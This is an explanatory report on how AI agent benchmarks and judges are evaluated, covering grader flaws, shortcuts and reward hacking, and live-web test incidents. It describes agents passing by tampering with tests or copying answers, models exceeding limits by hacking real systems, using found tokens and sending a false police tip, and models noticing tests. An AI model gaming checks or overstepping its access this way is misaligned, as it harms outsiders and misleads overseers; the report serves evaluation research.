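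AI judges do best on narrow questions of fact. They agree with people less about quality, but people also agree less with each other about it. In the GDPval comparisons, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is not very high, since two experts choosing at random would agree about half the time.

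MA-Bench compares its best judge set-up with the experts' majority vote, which gives 0.54, but compares the experts with each other in pairs, which gives 0.43. A majority vote is steadier than any one expert's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge beats the experts.

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence of good grading than agreement with human experts. Three small models that made GDPval-style comparisons for *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, which doesn't show that experts would agree with any of them. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics increased AI judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

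### Planted errors and polished fakes

Another way to test a judge is to give it work with known faults. Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors in agents' work, such as a changed price, a slightly wrong name or a link to the wrong page. The full EverydayBench grader caught 428 of them (90.7%). An AI judge that gave only one overall score caught 80.7%, and one that used the rubric without the other checks caught 83.1%. Changed values were the hardest for the full grader, which missed 17 of 120.

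The full grader also flagged 14 of 120 claims that the researchers had not changed. This matters because most claims in good work are correct. If one claim in twenty were wrong, a grader with these error rates would raise about seven false alarms for every three real errors it caught. The full grader also gave lower scores to the same work than the two simpler judges did. The researchers did not run those judges on the unchanged claims, so part of the full grader's advantage could come from being stricter in general.

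A polished presentation can mislead a judge about the quality of the work. In one architecture project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and that AI judges still can't reliably operate the software needed to do that. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, though it ranked the models in the right order.

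A longer answer may raise an agent's score in the same way. A judge that gives one overall mark can give a higher mark to ten pages of analysis because they look careful, while a criterion about the total cost gives no credit for the rest of the analysis.

Human experts also respond to presentation. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files, including their layout, its win rate rose by 5 points. Clients care about layout too, so the experts' response to it is not simply a bias. But Brand and Burnham note that it is unclear how much the experts judged the work as paying customers would and how much they relied on surface features.

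A model used as a judge may also favour its own work. GDPval's automated grader runs on GPT-5, and the gap between its agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was widest when it graded OpenAI's models. Vidgen and colleagues checked for this bias in APEX-Agents, where Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the leading agent. It wrongly passed itself on one of 84 criteria, about the same rate as for other models. The sample is small, but a true-or-false question about a share price leaves less room for favouritism than a question about which report is better.

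### Narrow criteria or an overall judgement

Narrow criteria are also cheap to grade. One of the graders tested by Dücker and colleagues marked all 2,464 criteria for $9.81, or 0.4 cents each. By contrast, three human evaluators taking 11 minutes per judgement would need about 130 hours in total to grade one agent on the 230 private projects of the Remote Labor Index. Narrow criteria also make repeated grading more consistent. When the AI judges in EverydayBench graded the same work five times, the overall scores typically varied by 4.5 points with a single general question and by 1.4 points with the full set of checks.

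However, criteria are most reliable when the task is most like a quiz. Most APEX-Agents tasks require only a message, often containing a particular number. *BankerToolBench* (2026) criticizes the APEX-Agents banking tasks because only 17% require a file and a typical rubric has fewer than three criteria. BankerToolBench requires complete spreadsheets and presentations, and the tasks that Dücker and colleagues took from it have a median of 104 criteria.

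On messier banking work, the grading software from APEX-Agents was wrong about 10.3% of the criteria, compared with 1.5% on its own benchmark. The best grader was wrong about 4.8% of the criteria that involved checking a single figure, 15.4% of those that involved tracing a figure between files, and 16.1% of those about visual style. A designer who keeps only the criteria that an AI judge grades accurately will therefore tend to remove the ones that make the task resemble a banker's work.

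An overall judgement can catch faults that nobody listed, such as the assistant leaving the bakery at its busiest hour. But it costs more than checking narrow criteria, and graders disagree more. A benchmark can combine the two methods by using narrow criteria for facts and totals and having a panel give overall judgements on a sample of the work. If the panel often rejects work that meets every criterion, the rubric is missing something.

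### What a win rate measures

A model's win rate against professionals depends on how good the work of the particular professional it is compared with was, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that the model can do 40% of the work. A second, equally good professional doing the GDPval tasks would win only about half of the comparisons, but that wouldn't mean they could do only half the job.

Suppose quality marks follow a bell curve and a client accepts any work marked above 60. Each row below compares a competitor with a professional whose marks average 70 with a standard deviation of 10.

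| Competitor | Average mark | Standard deviation | Win rate | Acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second professional | 70 | 10 | 50% | 84% |
| Steady model | 65 | 10 | 36% | 69% |
| Erratic model | 70 | 30 | 50% | 63% |

The erratic model has the same win rate as the second professional but produces acceptable work far less often. It also has a higher win rate than the steady model, although the steady model would satisfy the client more often.

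Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% were "catastrophic"), and 23% preferred GPT-5's work after all. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, but about 82% of its work was usable if we count everything that won and the 71% of losing work that wasn't rated "bad" or "catastrophic".

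Estimates of the time a model saves depend on which work counts as good enough to keep. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's work and, whenever it is not better than a professional's, redoes the whole task in 404 minutes. GPT-5's work is better 39% of the time, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. If the expert kept everything usable, the same formula would give a speed of about 2.2 times. The higher figure assumes that the client will accept weaker work, and neither figure accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

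## Tasks that can be passed without doing the work

In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a non-refundable ticket and return the money. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the fare rules forbid a refund, and refuses, so the correct database is the one it started with. An agent that stops at once, without reading the customer's message, also leaves the database unchanged and therefore passes.

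### Doing nothing and sending everything

To find out how many tasks have this fault, Zhu and colleagues ran the benchmark with an agent that does nothing and another that sends the customer everything in the database. Some tasks require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. The grader only searches the agent's messages for that fact, so it finds the right answer in the messages of an agent that sends everything.

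| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 38% (19 tasks) | 6.0% (7 tasks) |
| Data-dumping agent | 40% (20 tasks) | 9.6% (11 tasks) |

On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 38%, beating an agent running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Its lead grows on pass^*k*, the chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts. A real agent's pass^*k* falls as *k* rises, but the do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time and stays at 38%. No airline would want an agent that ignores its customers or one that would cause a serious data breach.

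The airline tasks are affected more because so many of them are requests that the agent should refuse. These are good tasks, since real customers make such requests and granting them costs money. The grader also works well except when the correct result looks the same as the starting point. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a successful conversation through the grader, and it passed. It failed when they changed one database entry or one required answer.

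Every task in SWE-bench has at least one test that fails on the original code, so an agent that submits nothing always fails.

### What later versions changed

*τ²-Bench* (2025), the second version of the benchmark, added more kinds of check. A task can now check the database, what the agent told the customer, which actions it took and whether statements about its conduct are true. A refusal task could therefore require the agent to look up the ticket first. But an agent that does nothing can still pass a refusal task that counts only the database check.

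The third version, from 2026, includes more than 75 task fixes. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the fixes corrected wrong expected actions, unclear instructions and impossible constraints, and added missing fallback behaviours. None of those descriptions mentions empty runs, so they don't show whether the problem is gone. The original repository now warns that its tasks are out of date, but researchers still use them. In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that an empty run satisfied 5 of the 115 original retail tasks, two fewer than the 6% figure implies. The difference may come from using a different copy of the tasks or a different counting method.

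Researchers at Princeton University instead removed faulty tasks. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the 26 that remain. The faults include wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous requests and dates that have already passed. A refusal task with a correct answer key has none of these faults, so it would stay in the set. If all 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes remained, they would make up 73% of the new set. The true share is probably much lower, and running a do-nothing agent once on the new set would measure it.

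### What a score of 50% means

Suppose an agent scores 50% on the original airline tasks, or 25 out of 50. If it passed all 19 of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, which we can call free tasks, then it passed only 6 of the other 31. In general, if *s* is the score and *f* the share of free tasks, the pass rate on the rest is

*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) = (0.50 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 19%.

The same score on the retail tasks, where *f* is 6%, would give 47%, so the correction matters much less there.

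The formula assumes that the agent passes every free task, but real agents often don't. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 model configurations on the 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored below 38%. GPT-4.1 passed 8 tasks (16%), for which the formula gives an impossible −35%. DeepSeek R1 passed 5 (10%). If the tasks and the grader were the same as in the do-nothing test, GPT-4.1 must have failed at least 11 of the 19 free tasks, and DeepSeek R1 at least 14.

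These agents presumably granted requests that they should have refused. The free tasks therefore do measure something in an agent that acts, namely whether it holds back when it should. To allow for this, let *q* be the agent's pass rate on the free tasks. Then

*p* = (*s* − *fq*) / (1 − *f*).

For a score of 50%, the result depends heavily on *q*:

| Pass rate on free tasks (*q*) | Pass rate on the other tasks (*p*) |
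|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 81% |

So 19% is the lowest possible figure, not the best estimate. Anyone who has the results for each task can report the two groups separately instead of guessing.

Designers could also pair each refusal task with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant, and award the point only if the agent gets both right. An agent that does nothing would then score zero on these pairs, as would an agent that agrees to everything.

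Removing free passes alone would not make the scores accurate, because the airline tasks also contain errors that lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%.

### Answers buried in extra text

The data-dumping agent succeeds because the grader checks for the right words and ignores the rest of the answer. Some tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, have the same weakness. WebArena also has tasks where the correct response is that no answer exists, and its AI judge accepts an empty reply for these. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks, and that the grading faults together raise agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

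The AI judge can be wrong about full answers too. One question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked it correct.

Short answers are also easy to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 5, a random guess passes 20% of the time, and at least one of five random guesses passes 67% of the time. The risk is greatest in benchmarks that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

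### Answers that a search can find

Some tasks are meant to test reasoning but have published solutions. Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, draws on scientific papers, and agents with web access often found the source paper and copied its solution. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 494 successful runs by two models and judged that 331 (67%) overstated the agent's ability, mostly because the agent had copied a published solution.

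Each model had made 480 attempts, so it is possible to work out how much of its score would remain without those runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Successful runs without a misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 283 (59%) | 99 (21%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 211 (44%) | 64 (13%) |

The figures in the last column probably underestimate ability, since some agents that copied a solution could have worked it out themselves. The figures also rely on an AI judge. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions.

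A scientist who finds that someone has already solved a problem should use the published solution, so an agent that finds one with a search engine is not necessarily cheating. The search spoils the score only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can derive the solution itself.

### A script that matches the best models

A task can also need so little from the model that an ordinary program does about as well. In ComtradeBench, built by some of the researchers who later exposed its faults, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with fixed rules and no AI model scored 96.8.

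The benchmark had two faults. The scaffold handled the hard steps, such as retrying after an error and removing duplicates, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's report about it, but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. A submission with no records at all scored 0.648 because it still earned credit for its form and report.

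The researchers then corrected each fault separately and both together, using a task with duplicate records. The table gives the results for four of the seven models. "True records" is a score that penalizes both missing and wrong records.

| Model | Scaffold does the hard steps, original grader | Scaffold does the hard steps, true records | Model does the hard steps, original grader | Model does the hard steps, true records |
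|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Improving the grader alone did not change the ranking, because the scaffold produced the same correct file for every model. When the models had to do the hard steps themselves, their results differed. But the original grader still gave Llama more than half the marks for entirely wrong work, and it scored GPT-5 well below Claude Fable 5, although both had submitted perfect records.

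Graders this weak seem to be uncommon. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues looked at nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, and found that only ComtradeBench's grader mainly checked form. They also gave five invented answers in the right format to the grader of GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and it rejected all five. For five of the nine benchmarks, though, they read the grader's code without running it.

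### Answers left within reach

An agent that can open files and run programs may be able to reach the answers or the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a protected archive, but an agent could still replace them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the jobs.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a later demonstration in which a program scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. In each case, the grader ran its tests inside an environment the program could alter and accepted the results.

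Benchmark designers sometimes give agents the answers by accident. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench shows the model worked examples before it starts, and some of the airline examples overlap with the test tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* therefore excludes that scaffold from its analysis.

An agent can get full marks without doing the task even when it has not tried to trick the grader. One task in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday jobs, is to summarize a book chapter. Shao and colleagues found a run in which the agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's own check marked the submission as invalid, but the grader still gave it a perfect score.

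### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned faults like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which designers can go through before they release a benchmark. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team's own summary, puts it at 43 items in three parts:

- Task validity: for example, whether the agent can reach the correct answers, whether files from one task are still there when the next begins, and whether a known solution passes.
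- Outcome validity: for example, whether an agent can pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer, and whether the grader notices the word "not".
- Reporting: for example, whether the designers admit known faults, estimate their effect and give the scores of trivial agents.

None of the ten benchmarks that the team assessed met every reporting item, and eight did not disclose known weaknesses.

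The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a certain command but did not check whether the command had run. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another kind, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a fault. The agents could reach a supposedly forbidden server from inside the test network, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

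CVE-Bench is a favourable case, because some of the people who wrote the checklist had also built the benchmark and knew where to look. The result also depends on who fills in the checklist. The 2025 assessment recorded no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified and described its evaluation process as secure, but it was one of the three benchmarks on which a program later scored 100% without solving any tasks. A ticked box therefore means only that the assessor found no fault.

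### Trivial baselines

Running a trivial agent takes almost no compute and directly tests whether a benchmark can be passed without doing the work. Of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 assessment, only GAIA reported such a result, the score of a plain search engine.

Each baseline detects only the shortcut it uses. An agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's refusal tasks, but detecting the published solutions in Frontier Science requires a baseline that searches for and copies them. Designers therefore need several baselines, such as an agent that does nothing, one that sends everything it can find, one that guesses at random and a script that follows fixed rules. If a baseline scores well, designers can repair the tasks it passes or at least publish its score beside the models' scores, so that readers can see, for example, that a model scoring 50% is only 12 points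 above a do-nothing agent scoring 38%.

Work that is almost right is a harder test for a grader than no work at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used such work to check existing graders before relying on them. For τ²-bench, they took an agent's run and removed its last change to the database. For SWE-bench Verified, they deleted one added line from the human fix. For command-line tasks, they stopped the reference solution partway or damaged one of its output files. They used a task only if its grader accepted the reference solution, gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs and rejected at least some of the other versions. They discarded any verdict that accepted clearly wrong work.

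They also built the idea into software that writes new graders. If a new grader accepts the untouched starting state of a task, the software has the grader rewritten once. This would catch many refusal tasks automatically if the grader has access to the conversation, since a polite refusal and silence look the same in the database.

### Shortcuts in AutoLab

In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published an audit of AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks. For each task, they examined the instructions, the files, one agent's log, its submitted work and the grader. They checked whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether the grader rewarded the result. They found shortcuts in 24 of the 36 tasks.

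| Kind of shortcut | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts work done in an unintended way | 11 | A speed test uses the same input in every trial |
| The agent can see hidden data or settings | 8 | The correct labels are in a folder the agent can read |
| The answer is public | 4 | Researchers have published the best known design |
| The task's data follow a predictable pattern | 1 | The search task always uses documents arranged the same way |
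| None found | 12 | – |

In one task, the agent has to find a sorting network for 16 items that uses as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order. The instructions mention that the best known network has 60 comparisons, and its design is public. The agent submitted that design and received full marks, although its log contains no sign of a search.

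In other tasks, the agent did not take the available shortcut. One task was to write a fast program for matching records between two tables, and the expected results were in a folder the agent could open. The agent never opened it and wrote a program that did the matching. Another task was to write a program that sorted 50 million numbers quickly. The test timed the program five times on the same numbers, so a program could have saved its first answer and returned it in the other four runs. The agent's program sorted the numbers each time.

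According to the paper's summary, 66.7% of AutoLab tasks had evidence of shortcuts and "reward hacking", which means earning a score in a way the designers did not intend. This figure counts every task with an available shortcut, including those the agent did honestly, so the agent cheated on fewer than two thirds of the tasks.

### Closing the shortcuts

Most of AutoLab's faults can be fixed with ordinary engineering. Nineteen of the 24 involve data that should be hidden but that the agent can see, or a grader that accepts work it should reject. Shao and colleagues recommend running the grader in a separate environment and creating the correct answers only there, after the agent has finished. For speed tests, they recommend using a new secret input for every timed trial, saving nothing between trials, and checking the whole output.

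New data can also remove patterns that the designers never noticed. One task from another benchmark asks the agent to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639, using code that looked like a reasonable statistical method. Shuffling the variables would remove the clue.

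These repairs don't make the work less realistic, since an employee wouldn't expect to find the marking scheme in a shared folder. Removing public answers is harder. A designer can block the web, as APEX-Agents does for a different reason, but that makes the task less realistic because most professionals have web access. Designers can instead write new problems with no published solution, but this takes experts' time and has to be done again once solutions appear.

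New inputs also make comparisons between agents less exact, because the agents no longer face the same test. This matters little for sorting random numbers, since any two sets of 50 million are about equally hard. For research problems, where versions can differ more in difficulty, a designer can prepare a set of hidden versions and give every agent the same ones.

### Does an unused shortcut matter?

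Shao and colleagues argue that any agent should need the ability being measured to score well on a benchmark, and that the benchmark's validity can't depend on today's agents not taking a shortcut. On this view, the record-matching task is faulty even though the agent completed it without taking the shortcut.

One could reply that only behaviour matters. If the log shows that an agent wrote a real program, its score is evidence that it can write one, and a folder it never opened doesn't change that. Shao and colleagues accept this for a single run, and did not count that run as misleading. Kirgis and colleagues also favour looking at behaviour, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. A benchmark that seems secure may still have one, and only someone reading the logs would find out that an agent had used it. If having a shortcut made a benchmark worthless, hardly any benchmark could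 be trusted, because nobody can prove that a benchmark has none.

Each position is right about a different use of a score. The record-matching result is good evidence about the agent that produced it. But people mostly use benchmarks to compare agents, including ones that don't exist yet, and open shortcuts distort those comparisons. Suppose two agents can each solve half of AutoLab's tasks, spread evenly over those with and without shortcuts, and that each task is simply passed or failed. The agent that uses no shortcuts passes 18 of the 36 tasks. The other passes all 24 tasks that have shortcuts and half of the remaining 12, for a total of 30. The leaderboard would show 50% and 83% for two equally able agents, and a developer who picked models by their scores would mistakenly choose the one that used shortcuts.

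Relying on behaviour also requires reading the logs of every run, which is not always dependable. The AI judge in the audit missed about a quarter of the copying in the labelled Frontier Science runs. Logs are even less useful when a model reproduces a solution from its training, because it can do so without opening a file or visiting a website. Repairing a task once usually takes less work than checking every future attempt at it.

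A designer should close a shortcut when it is easy to close, even if no agent has used it. Some shortcuts can't be closed without spoiling the task, and the logs are then the best evidence available of whether an agent took one. Kirgis and colleagues recommend publishing the logs with the scores so that others can check how an agent got its result.

The sorting network shows why that judgement can't always be left to a rule. The run was worthless as a test of whether an agent can search for a new design, but an engineer who needed a sorting network for a real product would have been right to do what the agent did.

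## Live systems, copies of them, and models that recognise a test

Blocking web access stops an agent from finding published answers, but people do much of their work on websites, such as booking travel and filing forms. To test an agent on that work, a designer can use the live site, a frozen copy of it or a simplified mock-up.

### One booking on three websites

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, and set 112 tasks on them. In one, a user wants to spend 12 to 14 December at the last place they rented in London with at least 4.5 stars. The agent has to book it and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. The table compares this task on the copy with the same task on Airbnb itself and on an imaginary mock-up.

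| | Live site | Frozen copy | Simplified mock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The full site, as it looks that day | Linked pages that look and work much like the original | One page with five flats and a "Book" button |
| Prices and free dates | Change all the time | Fixed | Fixed |
| Barriers | A login, and perhaps a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that blocks automated visitors) | None | None |
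| A wrong booking | Costs money and fills a real landlord's calendar | Disappears at the next reset | Disappears at the next reset |
| Marking | Someone has to check the account | A program compares the site's data before and after | A program checks which flat the agent picked |

On the mock-up, the agent only has to pick a flat from a list. The copy also tests whether the agent can work through several pages without losing track, which agents often failed to do. For example, an agent that had to buy two items on the copy of Amazon might click a wrong button, put only one item in the basket, and check out anyway. The best model in the 2025 paper solved 41% of the tasks, while people with three minutes per task solved 96%. Much stronger models have appeared since.

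A copy also lets testers create situations that they can't create on a live site. Garg and colleagues can slow down the network or make their copy of Uber fail to find a driver. Some of their tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, and the agent has to report that it could not do them.

A copy of a website mostly leaves out the world outside the site. Prices never change while the agent is comparing them, and no landlord reads its message. The agent starts out logged in, and Garg and colleagues deliberately removed CAPTCHAs. A high score therefore shows that an agent can use a site once it has access, but not that it can get past the measures many real sites use to block automated visitors.

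The copies store their data in the agent's browser, and the grader reads the result from there. An agent with low-level control of the browser can run any code on the page, so in principle it could write a finished booking into the storage without using the site.

### What live testing costs

Live sites change, and benchmark scores change with them, as OSWorld's did. Some tasks become impossible, such as booking a room for a date that has passed. A benchmark can use criteria that stay valid when the content changes, as EverydayBench does, but the site may still become harder to use over time. The simplest remedy is to rerun the old agent on the same day as the new one, though every comparison then requires two runs.

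The other cost falls on people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real systems:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
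- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

The best-known case began in July with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which said that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

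Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and in early October told the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

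Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since inventing a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form. On a frozen copy of the page, the same entry would have harmed nobody, and a grader that checked only whether the form was complete would probably have passed it.

Most of the other cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. While working on a researcher's statistics project, which was ordinary internal use and not a test, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact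 and that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the suspension. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every known case in testing, but this is weak evidence that they would stop new ones.

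Testing only on copies also has a drawback, because a copy contains a forgotten access token only if its designer thought to include one. These tests might therefore never have shown that Claude would use one. As a compromise, agents could read live pages but need a person's approval before submitting any form. That would have stopped the false tip, but probably not the requests to the property map, which didn't involve a form.

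### Exercises that reached real targets

Tests of hacking ability carry the largest risk to outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions by the two companies' models against third parties, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet.

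Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, but later scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious.

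If a model is falsely told that everything is simulated and believes it, it loses a good reason to be cautious and may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the UK institute could not tell whether its agents thought they were acting in the real world or in a fictional test.

### How a model can tell

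A model can also suspect a test when there is one. In REAL the signs are easy to see, since the addresses of its copies begin with "evals" and an agent finishes a task by opening a page called "submit". This hardly matters for a test of skill, because knowing that the rental site is fake doesn't help anyone find the right flat, though a model could still do badly on purpose. It matters much more in a test of conduct, such as whether an agent will lie on a form. The agent may behave well because it expects someone to grade its honesty, or badly because it thinks nobody real will read the form.

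*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the cues that reveal a test into three types. The format may look like an exam, with multiple-choice answers or formal wording. The model may remember the benchmark from its training data, or it may work out from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. As the title indicates, larger models rely less on format and more on context, so casual wording alone will probably not hide a test from them.

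For a designer, it is more useful to separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. If a model suspects a test because an office has only nine files, a better copy can reduce that suspicion. But an email that reveals an executive's affair just as the executive is about to shut the model down will look staged however realistic the inbox is.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, unprompted and prompted awareness. For unprompted awareness, researchers look for remarks about being tested in what the model writes. For prompted awareness, they ask the model to tell tests from real use. Asking gives the model a hint, so it measures what the model could notice if it thought about the matter. Looking for remarks misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and it can also raise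 false alarms. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), an AI model scanned transcripts for words such as "scenario" and "simulation", among other signs. When people read the flagged passages, every one from a model other than Claude was either a false alarm or ambiguous.

A model can suspect a test so often that the test becomes useless. In its 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic withheld the full results of three staged scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model, which later sent the false tip on the live web, had often said in all three that it suspected a test, and Anthropic expected that it also had suspicions it did not voice.

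The clearest comparison with ordinary use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that its measure flagged as tests 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. The second figure is a useful baseline because real users sometimes write things that look like test questions.

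### Whether suspicion changes conduct

OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct. Counting how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test can't establish that influence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs with such a remark and in 10% of the others. Suspicion of a test may have reduced the misbehaviour, or the scenarios that looked most artificial may also have offered the least incentive to misbehave. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the cues that suggest a test and keep the rest of the task the same.

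Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its accidental break-ins to make clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It found that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Believing it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attack in that case. But this is a single incident, and other models or tasks might give a different result.

Even without such an experiment, the share of suspicious runs limits what a test can show. Let *v* be that share, and let *mₛ* and *mᵤ* be the rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion. The test measures

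*m* = *v mₛ* + (1 − *v*) *mᵤ*,

so *mᵤ* can be as high as *m*/(1 − *v*). If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of all runs and suspects a test in 99% of them, its rate in unsuspecting runs could be anything up to 10%. If it suspects a test in 14% of runs, the limit falls to 0.12%. Silent suspicion would widen both ranges.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to get a low *v* is to use situations that really happened. Williams and colleagues start with recorded ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, and proceed as follows:

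1. They pick a conversation at random, cut it off after one of the user's messages and discard everything later.
2. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. A separate search looks for new kinds.
4. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

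With this method, the share of conversations flagged as tests stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the share in real traffic. If the real share is the 5.38% above, at most 14% would be flagged, whereas nearly all of the traditional tests were.

The replays also predicted behaviour fairly well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, and they made similar comparisons for earlier models. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance.

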